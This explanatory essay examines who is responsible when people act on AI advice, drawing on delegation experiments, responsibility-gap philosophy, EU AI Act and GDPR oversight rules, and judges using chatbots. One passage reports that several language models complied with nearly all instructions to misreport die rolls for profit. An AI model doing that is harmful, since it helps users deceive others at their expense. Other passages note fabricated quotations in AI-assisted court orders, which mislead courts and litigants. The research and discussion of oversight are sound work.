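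Real juries hear experts from both sides and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The chemotherapy cases also involved software the hospital had adopted for routine use. A doctor who typed the patient's details into a chatbot on her phone probably could not count on the same protection.

### Lying through a machine

If people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, they may ask it to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that rewards lying. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

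Some participants reported their own rolls, while others had a machine report them. Among those who used a machine, the share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave it instructions.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
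| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people do not have to spell out the lie. Someone who writes "if I roll a two, report a six" can hardly avoid seeing that she is cheating, but if she turns a dial toward profit instead, she can tell herself that she only set a goal and left the machine to work out how to reach it. Similarly, the bookkeeper might be unwilling to type "tell my employer I'm ill" but comfortable asking a chatbot for a letter that will get her out of her notice period. If the letter then mentions an illness, she may feel that the lie was not quite hers.

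The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates the difference. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the end counted as honest, so people choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they chose at random among the three sets of example data. However, the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues used the reported numbers instead of these categories.

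It is also unclear whether people sought deniability. In a second study, participants could choose whether to use the machine, and Köbis and colleagues expected more of them to do so when the instructions were vague. About half used it regardless of the type of instructions. People seem to have taken advantage of vague instructions when they had them, but were not especially likely to choose the machine because of them. The experiments did not measure how responsible participants felt, so a reduced sense of responsibility is a plausible but untested explanation for the lying.

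Ordinary written instructions, which are closest to how people use chatbots, produced less cheating than the dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a person and a language model, by their own account about a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty. There was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more than they asked the person. A written request can be vague too, but having to write it may make people notice what they are asking for.

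The larger difference was in whether the agents complied. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they would have earned more by complying. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of such requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79 percent. These models are now old, and telling them explicitly not to misreport the rolls reduced their compliance. But the result suggests that a compliant machine has a practical advantage over a human delegate for someone who wants an unfair outcome. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, 60 percent of the people who were handed the choice by another player chose the fair option.

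### Comparing the experiments

The effects in these experiments are hard to rank because the experiments measured different outcomes. A juror can think a doctor slightly less reasonable without finding her liable, and a person can admit to more responsibility without facing any consequences. None of the measures shows whether the blame is deserved. The experiments also used different baselines, with some comparing a machine's help to no help and others comparing it to a person's help.

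Leib and colleagues' experiment is the closest to the bookkeeper's situation, since the person received advice, still made the decision and was then judged by someone else. It suggests that her friend might blame her a little less than if she had not consulted the chatbot, and about as much as if she had followed a person's advice.

| Study | Who judged | What moved | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
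| Bartling and Fischbacher | Players who lost money | Punishment for an unfair split | From 4.27 to 1.31 points after passing the choice to a person; from 4.64 to 2.98 after passing it to a die |
| Faas and colleagues | The overseers themselves | Felt responsibility | Lower with one option; no significant difference between two, four and six |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | People imagining a loan team | The human's share of responsibility | 7 to 14 points out of 100 higher with an AI teammate than with a human one |
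| Leib and colleagues | Paid evaluators | Punishment for a selfish choice | From 5.41 to 4.34 points after selfish advice, whether from a person or an AI |
| Tobia and colleagues | US laypeople, 2020 | Rated reasonableness of a doctor | 1.22 points out of 7 higher if the AI agreed with her than if it disagreed |
| Tacconelli and colleagues | US laypeople, 2023 | The same rating | 0.42 points higher |
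| Brown University | Mock jurors | Share siding with the patient | 56% without AI, 50% if the AI made the same mistake, nearly 75% if it was right |
| Penn State | Mock jurors | Share finding a breach of duty | From nearly 75% to 53% if the radiologist also read the scan before the AI flagged it |
| Köbis and colleagues | Nobody; the outcome was behavior | Share of honest participants | From 95% reporting personally to about 15% using the dial |

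## Whether following a machine's advice leaves anyone responsible

The bookkeeper took advice before quitting, so her friend may blame her a little less, but the friend could be wrong to do so. One well-known philosophical argument implies that when a machine's advice turns out badly, there may be nobody responsible.

The argument was originally about machines that act on their own. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias pointed out that people usually decide who is responsible for what a machine does by asking whether it worked as its manufacturer said it would. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Assigning responsibility becomes much harder when a machine goes on learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts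 to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, where someone should apparently answer for a harm but no one meets the conditions for being responsible.

The same argument applied to advice might go as follows:

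1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Someone who follows opaque advice lacks the knowledge, because she cannot see how the model reached its answer.
3. The developer could not have foreseen this particular answer.
4. The model itself cannot be responsible.
5. So nobody is responsible.

The argument is weaker when the machine only gives advice. The executive had no control over where the elevator went, but the bookkeeper wrote her own resignation letter and could have torn it up. Since she had control, her only possible excuse is that she didn't know something relevant.

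### Ignorance that a person could have cured

The bookkeeper didn't know her notice period but could easily have looked it up, so her ignorance is a poor excuse. Similarly, a driver who skipped every inspection can't defend himself when his brakes fail by saying he didn't know they were worn.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do, but she is plainly responsible because she should have taken more care. Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. He challenges those who believe in such gaps to say whom a machine's independence excuses, if it doesn't excuse careless people.

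Some philosophers doubt that people ever deserve blame for carelessness, since a careless person may never have thought of the danger. Königs replies that, if they are right, the machine is not the reason no one is to blame. The bookkeeper would be just as blameless if she had relied on a half-remembered conversation.

She also didn't know why the chatbot recommended leaving, and she couldn't have found out for certain, but she probably didn't need to. Like a bank that uses credit scores nobody can explain, she needed some idea of how reliable the answers were, and if she had none, she could at least have noticed that. She chose to consult the chatbot and chose not to check any further, and she can answer for both choices.

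This doesn't make her responsible for everything that followed. Suppose she had read her contract, compared the chatbot's advice with what two people in her field told her, and given proper notice, and then a recession eliminated the jobs she was counting on. Nobody would be to blame, but that would be bad luck rather than a responsibility gap. Matthias accepts such cases too. In one example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, when it falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss.

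### What the developer could foresee

The company behind the chatbot could easily have predicted that the chatbot would sometimes answer questions about notice periods without asking what the contract said, even though the company could not have predicted that it would tell this bookkeeper, that week, that she could leave at once.

Matthias dismisses this kind of foresight in a footnote. He says that knowing 97 percent of elevators run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help with the question of responsibility. This seems too quick. A dairy with dirty equipment can't say which carton will make somebody ill, but it is still responsible for the illness because it knew enough to clean the equipment. Similarly, a developer who knows what kinds of mistakes a model makes, and roughly how often, knows enough to test for them, warn users or train the model to ask about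 the contract. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without properly advertising their dangers.

A developer who has done everything reasonable may be blameless for the errors that remain. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such errors to the occasional collapse of a bridge, which people accept as nobody's fault if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable care, since the standards are established for bridges but still disputed for AI. If this is right, it may be unclear whether a developer is to blame even when everyone agrees on what the developer did.

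### Whether the model could be responsible

Most writers on the subject assume that a machine cannot be responsible for anything. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* disputes this, and the philosopher Christian List has compared some AI systems to organizations, which people hold responsible as groups. If either is right, the argument for a responsibility gap fails, because the machine itself could be blamed. But blaming the chatbot would do little to excuse the bookkeeper, who would have been just as careless about her contract. One party's responsibility need not reduce another's, since two burglars who rob a house together can each be fully responsible for the robbery.

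In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports. Legal personhood allows a company to own property and to sue or be sued. If a chatbot had it, its developer could tell people with complaints to sue the chatbot, which would have no money unless somebody gave it some. The developer would still owe them as much as before, but this would be harder to see. The danger depends on how the law is written, since a legislature could make both the chatbot and its developer liable.

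### No gap, or four of them

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that the idea of a responsibility gap is confused. If some human is responsible for what the machine did, there is no gap. If no human is, the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, and he thinks it is a mistake to demand somebody to blame, as it would be after an earthquake.

The comparison with an earthquake is not quite fair to people harmed by a chatbot's advice, because a company built the chatbot and made money from it. They may reasonably want something from the company even if every engineer was careful, though they may not want to blame anyone. *Find the Gap* quotes Tigard himself as saying that when people hold others to account, they often want "to see that the future is better than the past". A blameless developer can still explain what happened and fix the model.

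Königs supposes that responsibility gaps exist and asks why they would matter. One fear is that developers will become careless if nobody can justly blame them. He answers that a gap arises only where people have been careful, so careless developers do not benefit from it. This seems right as a point about what people deserve, but in practice a careless company can claim that its model's mistake was unforeseeable, and outsiders may find it hard to prove otherwise.

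Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think both sides have concentrated too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, which can open separately.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A carefully tested model misleads a careful user |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
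| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | An agency refuses benefits using a contractor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to do it | An engineer thinks only about the technical benefits of a product |

Matthias described only the first of these gaps, and the second fits the bookkeeper better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expect people to be able to answer everyday questions such as why they turned down a job offer, which is very close to what the bookkeeper's friend asked. Her friend may not have wanted to blame anyone, and proving that the developer was negligent would not answer the question. The bookkeeper could answer it by working out which of the chatbot's reasons she agrees with.

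*Owning Decisions*, a paper on AI systems that support human decisions, separates blame from attributability, which is roughly whether an action expresses something about the person who did it. A person can be to blame for a decision that hardly expresses her. If a bookkeeper resigns on a chatbot's advice because its answer was the first one she saw, she is careless, but her resignation reflects little of what she values.

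### The moral crumple zone

People determined to find someone responsible may blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

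One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. As the nose rose further, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors but had not yet replaced this plane's. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

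Elish doesn't deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she focuses on how others had arranged the system around them. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency, although decades of research suggest that people are bad at taking over suddenly. Once the autopilot had met that standard, the human was the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

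Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way of seeing the error. After months of investigation, the fault had already been traced to the manufacturer by the time the press reported the accidents. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicized accident. They also seem more likely when the operator could see that something was wrong but would have had trouble correcting it.

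The same accident can involve both a crumple zone, which involves too much blame, and a responsibility gap, which involves too little. This is possible because Elish's argument is mostly about attributed responsibility, while Matthias's is about what people owe. If nobody deserves blame for a harm but the public insists on blaming somebody, the nearest operator is easy to blame.

### A doctor with ninety seconds

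Suppose a hospital uses a language model to recommend which emergency patients can go home. A doctor has ninety seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and her screen shows a short summary that the model wrote. She accepts a recommendation to discharge a man with chest pain, and he has a heart attack that night. His full record, which takes about five minutes to read, contains an abnormal blood test that the summary left out.

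By Matthias's reasoning, this looks like a responsibility gap. The doctor didn't know about the test and had no time to find it. The developer, let us assume, had tested the model well and could not have foreseen this omission. But the argument leaves out the managers who set the time limit. At ninety seconds each, the doctor gets through 320 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. If the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, about three will be wrong. The managers could know this without knowing which patients would be affected, and could also know that she would have little chance of catching the errors.

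They set the limit because a doctor who spent five minutes on every record would see only 96 patients per shift, and the model would save the hospital very little. Matthias makes the same point about a system for diagnosing lung cancer, which nobody would need if every machine could have an expert to supervise it. If the hospital now says that the doctor made the final decision, it is using her as a moral crumple zone.

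Giving her more time would make her more responsible only if she could use it. If she had fifteen minutes and the full record, she should have found the blood test, and most of the blame for missing it would be hers. Fifteen minutes with only the summary would hardly help her. But ninety seconds might be plenty if the screen showed abnormal results in red.

Her power to refuse matters in a different way. Suppose that when she rejects a recommendation to discharge someone, a colleague examines the patient. Then she only has to notice that she can't tell whether the model is right, and ninety seconds is long enough for that. Accepting the recommendation would be much harder to excuse, at least if she had some reason to worry about this patient more than the others, since her colleague couldn't examine all 320. But if the hospital disciplines doctors who reject more than a few recommendations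 per shift, she has little real power to refuse.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control. The doctor's case suggests why this could help. Better evidence helps a doctor only if she is allowed to act on it, and she may be free to refuse the machine's advice without knowing when she should.

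Even a doctor with no real power over individual cases has some responsibility, because she can complain about the time limit after her shift, when nobody is timing her. If she says nothing for a year, she is responsible for her silence, but less than the managers are for the limit, and very little if she would lose her job for complaining.

The hospital might try to settle the matter by having her sign a statement taking responsibility for every discharge. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. A signature could plausibly commit the doctor to explaining what happened and apologizing to the patient's family, but it can't give her knowledge or control she didn't have. If she has to sign to keep her job, the statement mostly protects the hospital.

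The managers may not be at fault either. During an epidemic, with hundreds of patients and one doctor, ninety seconds per patient might be the best anyone could offer. If the developer was careful too, the man's heart attack would be a plausible example of a real gap in culpability, although it might equally be bad luck.

### When every option wrongs someone

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it can be good if nobody has to carry the responsibility for what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision can satisfy them all. Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old but not both. She may have good reasons for saving the younger patient, but her obligation to the older one doesn't disappear, and she may feel guilty for years.

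Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice: people can persuade themselves that it was not really tragic, accept responsibility and live with the guilt, or delegate the choice to somebody else. Delegating to another person only moves the distress. Social media companies, for example, employ moderators to look at disturbing material so that users don't have to, and the moderators suffer for it. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, assuming that present-day AI systems feel no distress. But this relieves the doctor only if people don't then trace the responsibility back to her.

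Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. He argues that before people delegate a choice, they should openly discuss whether it really is tragic, and that they should keep enough hard choices for themselves to stay good at making them. He suggests that insurance funds could compensate people who are harmed. A lottery would also spare the doctor, but Danaher prefers a machine when the competing claims are not evenly balanced and need weighing.

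One objection is that bearing the burden shows respect for the person who loses. Robert Sparrow made this argument about autonomous weapons, writing that if nobody can be responsible for killing enemy soldiers, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The family of the 80-year-old might similarly want to know that somebody looked at his case and found it hard to let him die. Königs replies to Sparrow that there are other ways to show respect, such as monuments or a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a message. He is surely right if the machine saves more lives, but if it saves the same number and only spares the doctor's feelings, the family's objection is much stronger, and a minute's silence seems a poor substitute for having someone consider his case.

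Another objection is that somebody still chose the machine. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are as responsible for the result as if they had decided themselves. Danaher agrees that they are responsible for delegating, but not that they are responsible for everything the machine then decides. If two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, their choice of arbitrator can be reasonable even if they dislike the division.

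Danaher also replies that people often shouldn't be held responsible for the results of tragic choices, because no option was clearly right. But in those cases, a doctor who chooses without the machine doesn't deserve blame either. Using the machine would change how guilty she feels and how harshly others judge her, but not her actual responsibility. That may still be worthwhile, since guilt and unfair blame can ruin a career, but it is a weaker claim than saying the machine takes over responsibility she would otherwise have had.

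The argument is also easy to abuse. Danaher discusses the worry that companies will use complicated algorithms to hide their part in a harm, as critics accused Facebook of doing when its system let advertisers target antisemites. Calling a choice tragic could become another excuse. The bookkeeper could hardly use that excuse for her notice period, because she could have read her contract without wronging anyone.

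Danaher's conditions are hard to meet together. He says people should delegate only when they are confident that the machine takes the competing claims into account. But he sees some benefit in machines that don't reveal how they weigh those claims, since spelling out the weights would force somebody to face the tragic choice in advance. Hospital managers who don't know how their model ranks an 80-year-old against a 50-year-old have little basis for that confidence. If they do know and use the model anyway, they have already approved the choice.

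## Human oversight rules and what they do for accountability

Several laws now require human oversight of automated systems, meaning that a person must be able to understand, question and override what a system produces. This is a stricter requirement than having a human make every decision, which a hospital could truthfully claim even if it gave a doctor only ninety seconds per patient.

These laws do little for the bookkeeper when she asks a chatbot about her own life. But suppose she applies for a job in Vienna, and the employer's software ranks her 212th out of 240 applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and rejects the rest with one click. The bookkeeper may want to know who turned her down and why.

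### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, assessing people's credit and helping judges apply the law. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the rule on human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
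- stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

The recruiter can have all of these abilities without using them. If the software lets him open application 212 and move it up the list, the supplier has probably met its obligation, even if he never does.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, though "support" might cover it. However, the same article leaves organizations free to arrange their own resources, and a hospital could argue that this freedom includes deciding how many patients a doctor sees per hour.

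The duty about automation bias is especially hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it falls mainly on suppliers, although the bias also depends on people's work setting. A supplier can put a warning on the recruiter's screen but can't give him more time. An inspector could check that the warning is there but would struggle to find out whether the recruiter was "aware" of the bias. Warnings may not help much, since Skitka's students made about as many errors with the word "Verify" beside each instruction as without it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that nobody has yet set a clear standard for when oversight counts as effective.

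Without a standard, organizations may settle for paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked about human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though there are exceptions for police and border control. If each person would catch 60 percent of false matches and they work independently, together they will catch 84 percent, because both miss only 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If the second person knows that the first has confirmed the match and just agrees, the pair will still catch only 60 percent. In Skitka's study, pairs of students did no better than students working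 alone.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore buy ranking software in 2027 and keep using it without Article 14 ever applying, as long as the software's design does not change significantly.

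### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

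The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid by having somebody click a button at the end. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after receiving unfavorable information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain, it told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

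The bank could not have explained the score either, since lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at one. SCHUFA knew the reasons but said it had not made the decision, so OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company. The CJEU saw that reading the law narrowly would leave this gap, and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA therefore needs a legal basis for its scoring and has to give people meaningful information about how it calculates scores.

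The ruling depends on how banks behaved. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, stresses that the court relied on a German court's description, in which a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Suppose one bank refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores and another refuses 700. The score is very likely a decision for the first bank's customers, but it is hard to say whether it is one for the second bank's, because the court did not set a threshold.

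If the score is accurate, a loan officer who studies every file carefully will also agree with it most of the time. The reason for the agreement matters little to OQ's right to an explanation, because a low score means she is refused the loan either way. It matters more for judging the loan officer, which would require looking at the files where other evidence strongly contradicted the score.

A later ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), gives more detail on what the company must explain. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held that a company must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand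 which of her data it used and how.

The bookkeeper would have a strong argument under these rulings. The recruiter never saw her application, so the ranking determined her outcome as surely as a low score determined OQ's. Her case would be weaker if he had read a language model's summary of all 240 applications and rejected most of them on that basis. He would then have made some kind of judgment about her, though his judgments might have followed the model nearly every time.

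### A Colombian judge consults ChatGPT

Outsiders usually struggle to tell how much a person contributed to a decision. Courts are a useful exception because judges have to publish their reasons.

In Colombia, a single mother asked her health insurer to stop charging fees for her autistic son's treatment and to pay for transport to his therapy. When this failed, she brought a *tutela*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. A municipal judge ruled in her favor in December 2022. On appeal, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla confirmed that ruling in January 2023 and included in his judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT, along with its answers. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists the questions:

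1. Is an autistic child exempt from such fees?
2. Should courts grant tutela claims in these cases?
3. Is charging the fees a barrier to healthcare?
4. Has the Constitutional Court ruled favorably in similar cases?

The answers filled two of the ruling's seven pages, and the same Verfassungsblog essay argues that they determined the outcome. According to CBS News' *Colombian judge uses ChatGPT in ruling on child's medical rights case*, however, Padilla told a radio station that such programs could help draft texts but should not replace judges.

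The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) and concluded that Judge Padilla, not ChatGPT, had decided the appeal. He had stated his position, set out the constitutional rules and relevant precedent, and resolved the case before he consulted the chatbot. The ruling was therefore valid, but it would have been void if an AI had made the decision without a judge's own assessment.

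The Court's evidence for this sequence was Padilla's own statement and the order of the ruling. Neither is very strong. A judge who consulted a chatbot before making up his mind could still write a ruling that mentions it only after his own reasoning. The first judge had reached much the same result about a week after ChatGPT's release, which is better evidence that ChatGPT made no difference.

If Padilla really had decided beforehand, then two pages of his published reasons played no part in his decision, and the mother would have had trouble telling which reasons were his. The Court criticized him on similar grounds, saying that copying out the questions and answers was not enough to meet his duty of transparency, and that he had risked putting inaccurate information into a ruling.

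The Court then set rules for other judges. Until the courts approve a specialized tool, a judge may ask a chatbot descriptive questions, such as what autism spectrum disorder is, but may not ask how to resolve a case. This rules out Padilla's second question, whether courts should grant such claims. The rule is close to Cheng and colleagues' distinction between asking for a decision and asking for material.

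A descriptive question can be hard to separate from one that decides the case. Padilla's fourth question, whether the Constitutional Court has ruled favorably in similar cases, is descriptive. But for a judge who has to follow precedent, a "yes" would practically settle the appeal. The best safeguard here is to look up the cases.

Colombian judges who use a chatbot must meet several conditions, which the council that administers the country's courts has summarized for them (Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, 2024). They must tell the parties that they used it, explain why it was necessary and suitable, describe its limitations, and show where its output appears in the decision. They must also check that the information is real and fits the case, and keep personal data out of the tool. The Court also told judges to avoid "black box" algorithms, whose inputs and outputs are known but whose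 workings are not, and a literal reading of this instruction would rule out every chatbot.

The Court noticed that its conditions might cancel out the benefit of using a general chatbot, because phrasing the question carefully and verifying the answer can take a judge longer than doing the research directly. This seems to me a point in the rule's favor, since a judge who finds that checking takes too long has a reason not to use the chatbot. Skipping the checks would save time but put the people in the case at risk from errors.

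Lawyers in Colombia face a similar duty to check. El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema falló en contra de los empleados que utilizan ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 the country's Supreme Court penalized a lawyer for filing nonexistent, AI-generated legal material that he had not verified. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the judge who signs an AI-assisted ruling or the company that made the program should answer for errors in the ruling. Under the Constitutional Court's conditions, the judge must at least answer for failing to check.

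### Two withdrawn orders in the United States

Padilla disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, but in July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders whose readers had not been told that AI was involved. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a drug company. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools. Lawyers in both cases noticed serious mistakes in the orders, including quotations that did not appear in the cited cases and, in Wingate's order, people named as plaintiffs who were not part of the lawsuit.

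Wingate at first called his mistakes clerical. The fuller explanation came in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to both judges. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his office, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

These orders had excellent human oversight on paper. Each judge had the competence, the authority and as much time as he wanted, and each had a review procedure, but nobody followed it. The mistakes came to light because the other side had a lawyer who was paid to read the order closely and wanted it to be wrong. Most people who receive an automated decision about a benefit or a job have nobody to do this for them, so similar mistakes there would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

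The office that administers the federal courts had issued interim guidance that same July allowing judges and their staff to use AI. The office warned them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and told them to verify what the tools produce.

### Disclosing, verifying and giving reasons

The court rules ask a judge to do three separate things, and she can do any of them without the others.

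| Duty | What it would have changed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | The American lawyers would have known to look for invented quotations | A judge can disclose that she used a chatbot and still have followed it blindly |
| Verify its output | Neals's and Wingate's offices would have found the mistakes | Every citation can be correct although the chatbot chose the outcome |
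| Give independent reasons | Padilla would have had to state in his own words why the family should win | A judge can write the reasons after reading the chatbot's answer |

Disclosure mainly helps other people hold the judge accountable. It may also discourage her from consulting a chatbot, or from admitting it, if she expects the reaction the Swedish prime minister got.

Verification works best for facts someone can look up. A clerk can confirm in a minute that a quoted case exists. Verifying that the insurer's fees are a "barrier" to treatment is much harder, because that is a judgment about this family and what it can afford.

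The duty to give reasons comes closest to what makes a decision the judge's own, but it is the easiest to fake, because a language model can also write the reasons. A court could make this harder by asking judges to save a short, dated note of their provisional view before consulting any AI. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians who committed to a view first were no more accurate, so the note might not improve the rulings. But it would have given the Colombian court better evidence than the order of Padilla's paragraphs.

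### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, the best-known critic of oversight rules, examined 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee algorithms in government. He argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. He argues that the policies therefore do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system on the grounds that a human will check it. When the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the human.

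In Park's account of divination, the oracle makes a person's decision acceptable to others. Green describes the reverse, in which a person's signature makes a machine's decision acceptable. The public objects less to an algorithm that cuts benefits if a caseworker approves each cut. Unlike a diviner's pebbles, the caseworker can be blamed afterward, which makes her a likely moral crumple zone.

From 2014, Polish job centers used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Some clerks said they lacked time or worried about how their supervisors would react.

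More recent evidence also supports Green's first step. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with an AI's advice. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The cases were invented, so the professionals had less at stake than at work, but an employer or a bank would assign people like them to oversee such a system.

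*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, overstates the case when it says there is no evidence that human oversight works.

### When overseers catch mistakes

Some of the best evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and nobody told the staff. In a 2020 study, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff had been less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

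Independently of the score, the staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. They were also used to making these decisions, and overriding the computer was an ordinary part of the job. The Polish clerks officially had the same power, but they said they had little time to use it and some reason to fear doing so. Two offices are too few to prove that these differences explain the results. Although the staff were "less likely to follow" mistaken scores, they may still have let many through.

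The usual reply to Green is that oversight can work if the overseer has enough time, independent information and real authority, and if she sometimes refuses. The cardiologists who usually caught a model's fabrications had at least the time and the information. Green could accept most of this. He objects to governments assuming that human involvement makes a system safe, not to the involvement itself. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. The public would then review its case.

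The disagreement is partly about what must be proved and by whom. Article 14 lets an organization use a system if its overseers could catch the mistakes, whereas Green wants evidence that they do catch them.

### Four questions for a hospital or an agency

Four questions can help show whether an overseer does more than sign off. The table applies them to the hospital's discharge system and to an agency that uses AI to decide whose benefits to stop.

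| Question | Hospital | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who could have refused? | A named doctor whom nobody disciplines for sending patients to a colleague | A caseworker who can keep a payment going without her manager's approval |
| On what evidence? | The patient's full record, or the patient | The claimant's own account and documents |
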